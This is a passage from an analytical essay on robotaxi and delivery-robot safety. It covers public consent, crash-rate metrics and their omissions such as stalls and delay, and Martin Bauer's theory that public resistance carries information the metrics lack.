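St Paul's council only asked its planning commission to study the cars and suggest rules (Pofahl 2026, *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*). In New York, the dispute has been at the state level. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to let automated vehicles expand beyond New York City, and Rogelberg reports that union leaders kept pushing to contain the fleets.

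The Minneapolis monitor would have served both safety and employment. A person in the car could move it out of a fire engine's way or wave a pedestrian across, which would help with several of the failures residents describe. But monitors don't guarantee safety. KQED notes that the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a backup driver inside. The minimum wage has no obvious bearing on safety. Supporters were open about their concern for work, and council member Robin Wonsley spoke of the "economic and physical dangers" of robotaxis.

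If the cars became much safer than human drivers, the safety case for a monitor would mostly disappear, but the case based on jobs would get stronger, because companies would probably expand faster and displace more drivers.

In a statement published by the City of San Diego (2026), Elo-Rivera described the campaign as "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy". He told 10News that a community should have some say over new technologies that affect people's lives. Someone could agree with that even if they accepted that robotaxis are safe and that displaced drivers will find other work.

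### The argument from consent

Elizabeth O'Polka's "beta test" complaint can be spelled out as an argument:

1. Testing robotaxis on public streets exposes residents to risk.
2. Exposing people to experimental risk requires their agreement.
3. The residents did not agree.
4. So the test wrongs them, even if no car ever hits anyone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three need qualifying.

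**Exposure to risk.** Every car on the road exposes people to some risk, so robotaxis should be judged by whether they add to it. Rogelberg cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo's cars were involved in crashes at a lower rate than human-driven cars. If a Waymo ride replaces a ride with an ordinary driver, the average bystander may well be safer. Residents had a stronger case for calling the cars a gamble in August 2023, when Reynolds said the data for such a comparison did not yet exist.

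A lower average risk doesn't protect everyone equally. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed at the Burlingame construction site, but a road crew there could reasonably feel that the cars had added to its risk. It is also debatable whether Waymo's service is still an experiment after years of carrying passengers. New software or a new type of road can bring back some uncertainty, so the answer may differ between a familiar residential street and a freeway where the cars have recently started driving.

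The premise that people must agree first is most familiar from medicine, where a doctor may not try a new drug on a patient without consent, even if the doctor expects it to help. If the same rule applied to robotaxis, evidence that they are safe would not be enough to permit them, because residents would still have a right to refuse.

But a patient can refuse a drug without affecting what the next patient takes, whereas someone who refuses to share a road with robotaxis decides for the neighbours too. If everyone had to agree, hardly any change to a street could go ahead. Suppose each of the 10,000 people in a neighbourhood had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would agree is

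$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 1 in 22,000. Refusal isn't free of risk either. It leaves people exposed to human drivers, and nobody asked them to agree to that.

Learner drivers are a closer comparison than patients. They are inexperienced and practise among strangers, and nobody asks the pedestrians on their route for consent. Most people accept this because learners follow rules, have to pass a test and can lose their licence. The comparison doesn't entirely favour robotaxis. SFMTA told the Commission that Cruise's cars had committed violations that would stop any teenager from getting a Californian licence, yet staff were recommending approval because the safety plan was satisfactory.

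Defenders of the consent argument can also point out that most adults benefit from being allowed to drive and impose similar risks on one another, while a robotaxi company receives the fares and a pedestrian may receive nothing. This difference is real but limited, because children and many disabled people bear the risks of ordinary driving without being able to drive, and some of them could gain the most from robotaxis.

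So not every risk on the road can require individual agreement. A weaker, more defensible premise is that imposing a new and uncertain risk on the public requires a fair collective decision that the people exposed have a real chance to influence.

Residents did not individually consent to robotaxis. California required companies to get consent from passengers, who could have taken another taxi, but not from people crossing the street.

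San Francisco residents did have representatives, however, since Californians elect the legislators who write the state's laws and the governor who appoints the commissioners. If a fair collective decision is enough, the August 2023 vote could count as one. But San Francisco has only about 2% of California's population and was taking on much of the early risk, while the whole state would benefit if the technology succeeded. The officials closest to the residents were asking for slower expansion.

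Not everyone in the city agreed with those officials. Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support, including some from the American Council of the Blind, Self-Help for the Elderly, several San Francisco community groups, and business and industry associations. The Mayor's Office of Disability opposed it. Letters from organisations can't show what most residents thought, but this split shows that disabled people's interests differed.

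Giving the decision to cities would bring it closer to the people affected, but it would still not be unanimous. A city majority can outvote a neighbourhood, just as a state can outvote a city. Chicago went further and let one council member keep additional delivery robots out of a single ward, but some of that ward's residents presumably wanted them. In Minneapolis, voters had elected both the council members who supported the ordinance and the mayor who vetoed it, so it is hard to say which decision better reflected what they wanted.

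The weaker premise does make the procedure important. San Franciscans could speak for hours before the vote, but under the Commission's rules an objection to the policy itself was not a valid ground for protest. Residents would have had to object to the policy before the 2020 order, when the city's streets had no driverless cars. The Commission gave notice of Waymo's application through its Daily Calendar and its mailing lists for earlier proceedings, which few residents are likely to read. SFMTA also warned that approval would let the service area, hours and fleet grow without further public input.

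Under a fairer procedure, the Commission might have heard every objection and still reasonably concluded that the benefits were worth the risk. But residents would then have had less reason to feel that the companies and the state had enrolled them in a test.

On the weaker premise, a fleet could wrong the people around it because they had no fair hearing, even if it drove identically to a fleet in a city where residents had one. The driving data would not show this difference, but a developer could still address it, for example by expanding in the steps San Francisco proposed and publishing its stops before each step, even where the law required neither.

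## What do the usual safety metrics measure, and what do they omit?

Companies and regulators usually judge the safety of robotaxis by their crash rate, which is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. A raw count of crashes could make a growing fleet seem more dangerous even if its driving had improved. Whoever calculates the rate has to decide which crashes and miles to count, and which human drivers to compare the cars with.

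### How researchers build a crash rate

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. They began with the crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Companies filed 1,692 between July 2021 and December 2024, but many described the same event, and merging them left 977 incidents. The researchers kept 736 of these after dropping incidents on private property, incidents with a person driving, and incidents that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

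Those 736 incidents were still not comparable with human drivers' crashes, because the human figures come from police records and people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Robotaxi companies had to report practically any contact until the federal threshold rose in June 2025. So the researchers read the companies' accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents (22%).

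Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver inside. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their rates. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period:

$$\frac{64 \text{ crashes}}{50 \text{ million miles}} = 1.28 \text{ crashes per million miles}.$$

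Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

Both figures count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Counting this as one crash in 200 miles would make a robotaxi that crashed once in 100 miles look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, though all three vehicles had the same crash rate. Waymo gives this example on its safety data page and warns that the mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes instead of vehicles.

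The 68% figure also combines very different results across cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the data cover few miles, it was slightly higher. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. The IIHS data fit that explanation. Injury crashes made up 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if minor crashes in San Francisco often went unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's San Francisco rate was 76% lower, but that figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

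### Waymo's own figures

Waymo has published crash data for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. It reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. Its cars were in about three of the most serious crashes, compared with about 58 that would have been expected for human drivers over the same distance.

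The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

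By driving carefully, a robotaxi can avoid rear-ending the vehicle in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

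These results are consistent with earlier work. Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. As Waymo summarises it, the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at junctions. The reductions have barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police records and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over about 25 million miles.

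Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so one or two crashes either way would change the result considerably. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately.

### How fair is the human benchmark?

A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same roads at the same times. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the available human mileage figures are annual averages. This could matter, since 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night, when people crash more often, the comparison understates Waymo's safety. Other mismatches could favour the company.

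Waymo also has to account for human crashes that are never reported to the police. It assumes these make up 32% of injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to match. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate.

Injury rates can also overstate the safety of driverless cars, because an empty car has fewer people to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined fairly serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its cars, and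 that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. This reply is persuasive, since airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Empty cars probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a rider. Passengers care about crashes per useful mile, and counting only the miles with a rider would nearly double the injury-crash rate, though it would still be about 65% below the human benchmark. The calculation is different for trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or not at all. Those trips put more cars on the road, and a low crash rate can only limit the harm they add.

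Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and a driver swerved round it into a cyclist, the crash would not count. Waymo excludes these crashes because police records don't count untouched vehicles either, so including them only for Waymo would be unfair. That is a good reason, but the comparison therefore omits this kind of harm on both sides. One San Francisco resident in Nordhoff's collection complained that the cars' "sudden, persistent stops" made other vehicles move more erratically. If robotaxis provoke more of these crashes than human drivers do, the comparison will be too favourable to robotaxis.

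People also disagree about what standard driverless cars should meet. Streetsblog called the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's chief executive makes the opposite complaint, that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both complaints can be right, since a car may be much safer than the one it replaces and still have faults that its developer could fix.

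Outside researchers still depend on the companies' own accounts of their crashes. Jang gave these accounts to a language model and asked which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage suggested it was the driverless car, but the model gave that answer in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Of 112 accounts of crashes in which an airbag had opened, at least 20 did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts themselves, but they could not judge details that a company had left out.

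None of these objections comes close to explaining away the large difference that Waymo and the IIHS report. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong, but it doesn't extend to companies that keep their mileage private.

### Why California gave up counting disengagements

California long required companies testing the cars to report a different measure, disengagements. A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over because the technology has failed or the situation seems unsafe. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies with testing permits had reported disengagements every year since 2014. The DMV said it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, although miles per disengagement can be used to rank them.

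A company that tests in heavy traffic and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tests on quiet roads, even though it may be the more careful company. The other company could lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make testing more dangerous. The count also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

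Disengagement reports also covered less and less of the driving that residents encounter, because companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. California abolished the reports in April 2026 and replaced them with counts of more specific events.

### What delivery-robot companies publish

Sidewalk delivery robot companies publish nothing like Waymo's data page. They mostly publicise figures about scale, such as how many deliveries Starship has made or how many robots Serve runs. Coco claims one bus shelter crash in more than a million miles, but that figure doesn't measure how often its robots bump into people.

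Coco and Serve report safety incidents to Chicago, but it is hard to judge whether the handful they reported in 2025 was a good result. Police don't record how often pedestrians bump into one another, so there is no human benchmark. Bicycle couriers or delivery cars might be a better comparison, but they mostly use the road, where they put different people at risk.

A collision count would also miss the obstruction that Chicago residents mostly complain about.

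### The costs that a crash rate leaves out

On its page, Waymo answers a question about the danger of cars that stop unexpectedly in the road. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits the stopped car, but the crash rate does not measure delays to the traffic behind it, whether they last one minute or forty.

Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, argue that safety should also cover the people a ride affects, including everyone the car passes on the road and at the kerb. Both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Many of the costs to those people aren't injuries, and they fall mostly on people who get nothing from that particular ride. California's regulators now require companies to report some of them:

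| Cost | Who bears it | What companies must report in California |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Bus passengers, drivers and cyclists behind the car | Stoppages, and how many minutes the more serious ones last |
| Blocked lanes | Other road users; people waiting for an ambulance or fire engine | Stalls that need a human driver, and whether they blocked emergency crews |
| Near misses | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers | Some hard braking, but only during testing |
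| Noise | Residents of streets where cars wait or circle | No separate measure |
| Fright | Pedestrians and passengers | No separate measure |
| Loss of eye contact | Pedestrians and cyclists working out who goes first | No separate measure |

The DMV, one of two agencies with rules on stalled cars, requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the DMV previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long the car was stopped, what they tried before a person took over, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency crew. The required details do not include how many people had to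 wait.

The definition excludes many stops that would annoy other drivers. If a Waymo sits in a junction for six minutes until a remote worker's advice gets it moving, it does not count as immobilized, because nobody drove it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) uses a broader category. Its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies with more than 300 passenger trips a quarter to report "stoppage events", in which cars are not moving when they should be. CPUC previously counted collisions, citations, complaints and pick-ups too far from the kerb, but did not ask for details of stoppages.

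Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a list from an independent tracker, shows 935 driverless stoppage entries for Zoox over 50,433 driverless trips in the second quarter of 2026, or about one entry for every 54 trips. Hubbard counted about four stops with remote help for every 100 Waymo rides. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they are a poor basis for comparing how often the two companies' cars stall.

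The public also doesn't see all the data on stalled robotaxis. After a power cut left Waymos stalled around San Francisco in December 2025, a company representative declined to tell the CPUC how many had stopped, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later disclosed stoppage data for the outage in a filing to the CPUC, but continued to claim that the fleet-level stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential. San Francisco's emergency agencies had only partial records of how the stalled cars had affected their work.

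Near misses are harder to report because people disagree about what counts as one. California uses hard braking as a rough substitute. During testing, companies must report when a car brakes hard for at least half a second and slows by about 7 miles per hour or more, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35. That excludes most quiet residential streets, where a company may not have to report a car that stops inches from a child. The rule also excludes cases where a car fails to brake and misses a cyclist by luck.

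Noise, fright and the loss of eye contact with a driver may appear in complaint counts if someone complains, or in police notices if the car also breaks a traffic law, but otherwise they leave little trace. A developer could measure some of them, for instance by recording sound levels on streets where its cars wait or by asking pedestrians whether they knew the car would stop.

### Twelve crashes averted and 500 hours lost

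An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles, which is about a week of driving for Waymo according to Waymo (2026). It has 1 crash per million miles, and human drivers would have had 4, close to the rates that Teoh and colleagues found. The fleet averts

$$4 \times (4-1) = 12 \text{ crashes}.$$

Suppose its cars also stall once every 20,000 miles, and each stall delays 30 people by 5 minutes. There are 200 stalls, and the total delay is

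$$200 \times 30 \times \frac{5}{60} = 500 \text{ person-hours}.$$

Those 500 hours add nothing to a crash score, which would be the same if the cars never stalled or stalled ten times as often.

The fleet may still do more good than harm. Most people would accept 500 hours of delay, spread over 6,000 people, to prevent even one serious injury. The averted crashes would have blocked roads too. If each had delayed 100 people by half an hour, preventing them saved 600 hours, more than the stalls took. If the crashes would have been milder and on quieter streets, the fleet could have caused more delay than it prevented. The crash score doesn't include delay, so it can't be used to determine which is true.

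The total also doesn't show who loses the time. If most of the stalls happen on one bus route, the same passengers may be late for work every week, while the people who avoided a crash are spread across the city and won't know they avoided one.

### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

A measure that leaves something out does more damage once a developer tries to improve it. Suppose a robotaxi's sensor fails on a street with a bike lane along the kerb. The car can stop in its lane, or it can cross the bike lane and pull over. Say that pulling over carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash with a cyclist or parked car. Stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 200,000 chance that someone runs into it from behind, and delays 30 people by 5 minutes, or 2.5 person-hours. (These numbers are invented too.)

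A developer who only wants fewer crashes will have the car stop in the lane every time. To include the delay, let $c$ be the number of hours of delay that would be as bad as one crash. Stopping in the lane is the better choice only if

$$\frac{c}{200{,}000} + 2.5 < \frac{c}{100{,}000},$$

which means that $c$ must be more than 500,000 hours, or about 57 years of one person's time. If the crash would kill the cyclist, many people would accept that price. If it would scratch a wing mirror, nobody would. Minor crashes are common, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. But a score that counts every crash equally favours stopping in the lane in both cases, and would still favour it with a full bus or an ambulance behind the car.

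Developers can sometimes reduce both crashes and delay. On a blind bend, pulling over may be both safer and less disruptive. Software that copes better with dark traffic lights could reduce stalls without causing more crashes. Improving a partial measure worsens what it omits only when the two conflict, and a developer under more pressure to improve the score will make more of those trade-offs. Outsiders can't tell how often Waymo makes them, because it also judges new software by internal criteria that cover more than crash counts.

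California now requires companies to describe how a failing car reaches a minimal risk condition. It also counts immobilizations, which gives developers a reason to avoid blocking lanes. But a stall counts only once a person has to retrieve or drive the car, so a company could lower its total by leaving a car in a junction for longer while remote staff keep trying to advise it. Counting every stop of more than a minute would remove that incentive, but it might encourage developers to send cars through junctions that their software had not interpreted correctly.

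## Why might resistance carry information that the metrics lack?

A crash rate leaves out delay, noise and fright. Martin Bauer's doctoral thesis in social psychology, *Resistance to Change* (1992), offers a reason to think that people who resist robotaxis can supply what is missing, even though a company with cameras on every car might be expected to know more about its fleet than they do. Bauer argues that resistance works in a project much as acute pain works in a body.

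### Pain in a runner's knee

Suppose a runner's knee suddenly hurts. The pain draws her attention to the knee and makes her consider whether to keep running. She slows down or limps, which protects the joint while it heals, and she may choose a softer path next time. Bauer calls these functions attention allocation, evaluation, alteration and learning. Pain is useful partly because it is unpleasant. People born unable to feel it tend to die early because they don't protect minor injuries.

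On this theory, resistance can do the same for an organisation introducing a new technology. Imagine that residents keep complaining about delivery robots outside one restaurant. The company examines that stretch of pavement and decides that its rule for waiting robots is at fault. It limits how many can wait there, then applies the limit when it expands to the next neighbourhood. Collision reports would not have prompted the change, because no robot had hit anyone.

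Bauer took the comparison from a 1954 article by the management scholar Lawrence, who wrote that resistance, like pain, shows that something is wrong but not what. A problem in an internal organ can even cause pain at the surface of the body. Similarly, people who burn a robotaxi may be angry about something other than robotaxis, as the slogans in Los Angeles suggested. The analogy is therefore a reason for developers to look for the cause of resistance, but not a reason to do whatever protesters ask.

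Bauer concedes several differences between pain and resistance. Organisations don't feel anything, so resistance resembles pain only in its effects. Pain travels along fixed nerves, but a complaint can take any route through an organisation, and anyone along the way can stop it. People usually locate a pain quickly and take longer to act on it, whereas with resistance they get worked up long before anyone has pinned down the problem. In *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, Bauer (1995) called his development of the idea speculative. In the thesis, he also thanks friends who, after years of discussion, still did not think pain was a good analogy.

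### A computer system for small Swiss banks

The evidence comes from Raiffeisen Switzerland, a group of about 1,200 cooperative banks. Most of the branches Bauer visited had a staff of one or two. From 1983 the group developed a central computer service for branches that could not afford their own systems. Bauer reconstructed the project up to 1991 from two opinion surveys, 134 internal documents and 34 interviews, held with the project's task force and in 24 branches. The surveys had 305 and 326 respondents according to the thesis's abstract, but 314 and 293 according to its conclusions.

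The 1985 survey included questions about whether people were willing to enter their own data and invest in a new system. Larger branches were more willing, while those with a large share of their local market were less willing. But size, market share and age together explained only 15% of the variation. Branches that head office staff rated as resistant tended to give less favourable answers, which supports those ratings.

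In the summer of 1989 Bauer asked the 24 branches what was wrong with the service. They made 510 criticisms, covering 225 separate points, which he passed on to the task force. Two years later the bank had solved 38% of the points. It had solved 45% of those about how branches organised their work and 34% of those about data entry, probably because changing data entry meant reprogramming. About 40% of all 225 points could be solved but had not been. The rest could not be solved because of hardware or money, or were misunderstandings in the task force's view.

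If resistance is a source of criticism, resistant branches should have made more criticisms. They made 36 on average, compared with 25 from branches that accepted the system, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15). The averages are also hard to reconcile with the total of 510 criticisms, because they imply about 750. The difference was clearer within the resistant group, where financially strong branches made 42 criticisms and weak ones 23. This comparison covered only 11 branches, but it led Bauer to distinguish outspoken from silent resistance. Few complaints from a branch therefore would not necessarily mean that it had few problems with the system.

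It is harder to say whether resistance caused the improvements. The bank made about 70 changes around the time of the interviews. But Bauer had collected the criticisms himself and reported them to managers, so they reached management in a way they normally would not have. He acknowledges that he could not separate the effects of resistance, his own intervention and the project's ordinary development. He also calls Raiffeisen an atypical bank and says his counts were too small for a proper statistical analysis over time. The study makes it plausible that resistance can improve a project, but it can't show how often that happens.

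### How organisations lose the signal

Bauer thinks that organisations block awareness of resistance, much as the body can block pain after a bad injury for long enough to escape danger. Every member of Raiffeisen's task force knew that users were resisting, and they talked about it in interviews. It rarely appeared in the project's documents, though Bauer found no order to suppress it.

The simplest way to lose the signal is for staff to pass on some messages and drop others because something else seems more urgent. Waymo preferred to avoid an angry man's street in Chandler, which could also have lost the signal by ending the trouble without revealing its cause.

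Staff can also describe a problem too vaguely for anyone to act on it. Raiffeisen's team avoided the word "resistance" and wrote about "acceptance" or user scepticism. A robotaxi company could similarly log "pedestrian interaction, no contact" when a car has started driving towards a family halfway across the road.

An organisation can also treat each objection as a one-off with no implications for the whole project. Sometimes this is correct, as it may have been when Coco blamed a single error for its cluster of robots in Lincoln Park. But a company that explains every incident separately will miss patterns, such as several incidents happening outside the same kind of restaurant.

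Finally, an organisation can record an objection accurately and do nothing about it. Bauer compares this to a rare condition in which patients report intense pain that doesn't bother them. He experienced this failure in 1989, when he tested the bank's software. Members of the task force accepted many of his criticisms but said they had no time or money to act on them. This failure may be hard for outsiders to spot, because the organisation can show them records of the objection as evidence that it listened.

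Bauer predicts that a project is more likely to fail if its managers block resistance for a long time, and that the dispute may turn into conflict over every later change. This gives developers a reason to look for blocked complaints. But his model attributes the absence of resistance to what happens inside the organisation, even where users might simply be content. If complaints indicate a fault and silence indicates suppressed complaints, no observation could count against the theory.

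At the bank, he could partly guard against this by comparing the documents with what people said in interviews. In a city, researchers could survey a random sample of residents in an area with few complaints, such as Chicago's 34th Ward. If most of them did not mind the robots, the lack of complaints there would be good evidence of acceptance.

### Changing a project or ending it

Taking resistance seriously may not require a developer to give up the project. Bauer hypothesizes that effective resistance usually alters a project without halting it, even when the people resisting wanted it stopped. He calls this the resistance paradox. Raiffeisen fits this pattern because it kept its central service and changed many of the details.

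But the thesis also defines resistance as effective when it leads to changes, which makes the hypothesis partly true by definition. A fairer test would take every campaign against a technology, including the failures, and count how many projects ended, changed or carried on as before.

Bauer (1995) describes a wider range of outcomes in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology*, a chapter on three post-war technologies. Opponents of nuclear power delayed some plants and pushed up safety standards, which made the electricity more expensive. They also ended a project in Austria, which built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, held a referendum on it in 1978 and never started it up.

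The record for delivery robots is similarly mixed, from Toronto's ban to the partial limits in Chicago's 1st Ward. Resistance can also move a project somewhere else without improving it. If a company shifts its robots from a ward where many residents complain to a quieter one, its complaint count may fall even though the robots are no better. People on the new route may have the same problems but less experience organising.

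### Why "technophobia" is a poor explanation

This assumes that people resist because of something in the technology or the way a company uses it. If they resist because they are afraid of new things, their resistance would be better evidence about them than about the machines.

Bauer (1995) shows in *Technophobia* that this explanation keeps coming back. In the nineteenth century it was "siderodromophobia", a diagnosis for bad reactions to railways, including agitation at the mere sight of a steaming locomotive. In the 1980s it was "cyberphobia", a supposed fear of computers that American psychologists measured by questionnaire and offered to treat. Bauer counted 298 publications on cyberphobia and related ideas between 1980 and 1992.

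He makes three criticisms of the idea, the first being that the diagnosis is weak. A phobia is an extreme fear of something that the sufferer recognises as harmless. But the cyberphobia questionnaires asked people whether they agreed with statements such as that society put too much emphasis on computer education, which someone could believe calmly.

The researchers also defined the condition statistically, by looking for people at the negative end of a range of scores. If they always counted the most negative tenth as phobic, a tenth of the population would have the condition no matter how good computers became.

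Bauer's last criticism, and the most important for developers, is that calling resistance a phobia blames the user, who then gets therapy while nobody fixes the badly designed machine.

A general fear of technology would also be an odd explanation for some of the best-known objections to robots. Josh Robertson and Ainsley Harris both liked Chicago's robots before objecting to them, and many of the San Franciscans in Nordhoff's collection complained about particular manoeuvres.

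Rejecting the diagnosis doesn't make the objections correct, though. Whether people are calm or frightened doesn't determine whether they are right about what a car did. Even the man with the revolver in Chandler was thinking of a death that had actually happened.

### What bystanders know

Bauer's theory concerns bank staff, who used the computer system every day. Applying it to people on the street requires a further argument. Bystanders see things that a developer's logs don't record, and they have only weak formal channels for reporting them, so they express some of what they know through resistance.

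Bystanders know what a robot's movements meant for them, which its logs can miss. A robotaxi records its speed, its position and video from every side, so it captures far more of its own movements than any pedestrian could. The log of the car that stopped beside a family at the kerb could show how long it waited, but only the family knew that they had taken this as an offer to let them cross. A delivery robot's log might place it on a kerb ramp in Pittsburgh without recording that the student in the power wheelchair needed that ramp to get off the road.

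In other cases, such as blocked driveways, the data probably exist but nobody has thought to count the incidents. One complaint may lead the company to search its records and find the same problem at hundreds of driveways.

The bank study suggests that resistance may reveal few new problems. Few of the branches' criticisms were entirely new to the task force. Bauer concluded that writing them down mostly added pressure for changes that some staff already wanted but needed time, money and political support to make. Similarly, an engineer at a robotaxi company may already know about the blocked driveways but have failed to interest anyone in them. In that case, managers would learn little from resistance about what the cars do, but they could learn how much people mind, which a crash rate also doesn't measure.

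Bystanders can also be wrong. The task force classed 10% to 20% of the branches' points as misunderstandings. It was judging criticisms of its own work, so the true share may have been lower. But the branch staff knew the system well, whereas a pedestrian may see a robotaxi for a few seconds and have to guess why it stopped.

Bauer assumes that the bank's staff wanted their work to be efficient, as managers did, and disagreed mainly about how to achieve it. A bystander may not share any goal with a robotaxi company. The theory therefore works best when a company has executed its plans badly or overlooked interests it could accommodate. It is less helpful in disputes over whether to deploy at all, because its analogy between resistance and pain doesn't cover objections on principle.

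### Voice without exit

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change the organisation (voice). Either can alert managers, but when people leave, managers lose revenue and may have to guess why, whereas people who complain can explain the problem.

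Raiffeisen's branches could leave the central service or criticise it. The service had 294 customers in November 1990 and 260 in December 1991, a loss of nearly 12%. One branch that left had accepted the new system and even volunteered to test a version of it. Its departure surprised the task force, which could find no clear reason for it. The resistant branches mostly stayed and kept criticising. Bauer suggests that this kind of criticism may strengthen people's ties to a system, but he had too little data to test the idea.

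A passenger who dislikes Waymo's service can take a bus or another taxi. A bystander isn't a customer, so if she crosses at a different junction or, at great expense, moves house, the company loses no fare and has no reason to notice. She can only complain or protest, which Hirschman called "voice". He argued that where people can't leave, managers have to rely entirely on voice to learn that something is wrong.

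Some bystanders find it very hard to be heard, as Li Gordon-Washington did when she tried to report her collision in Philadelphia. But Chicago at least takes robot complaints on its 311 line, so weak formal channels should explain more of the resistance in some places than in others.

That variation makes the explanation testable. If people obstruct robotaxis because nobody listens, obstruction should fall after a city opens a complaint line and companies visibly act on what they hear. Recorded complaints might well rise meanwhile. If people kept placing cones at the same rate, frustration over the lack of a channel would look like a poor explanation.

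In a 1995 chapter, Bauer draws a related distinction between opposition, which stays within established procedures, and resistance, which takes innovators by surprise. In those terms, the San Diego council's resolution was opposition, and putting a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet was resistance. Bauer argues that activities can change from one to the other as institutions open or close.

Bauer predicts that managers will notice resistance sooner if they regard the people behind it as powerful. He thinks that senior managers who refused to use computers probably did a great deal to make suppliers design more user-friendly ones, and that the same refusal from office workers would have attracted less attention. Resistance to robotaxis and delivery robots can also get uneven attention, because a fire chief can testify before a regulator while someone who works nights may be asleep during the hearing.

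The problem may be worse for bystanders than it was for the bank's branches. Raiffeisen's service could not succeed unless branches used it, so the task force had a reason to listen even to small branches. A robotaxi company needs permits and passengers, but it can usually operate without any particular pedestrian's goodwill. Strong resistance may therefore reflect the influence of the people complaining as much as the harm they suffer. People with the least effective ways to complain may not resist at all, especially if they expect to be mocked like the wheelchair user in Pittsburgh.

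### When knowledge comes out as resistance

The conclusion is only that some of what bystanders know appears as resistance. People can also resist without such knowledge, or have it and not resist. Bauer's analogy with pain allows for both cases, because pain and injury don't always occur together. Pain can persist after an injury has healed, and some people feel pain in a limb they have lost. He compares this phantom pain to resistance over past grievances or things that never happened. San Franciscans who remember Cruise's cars blocking their street could still distrust Waymo's after the problem has gone.

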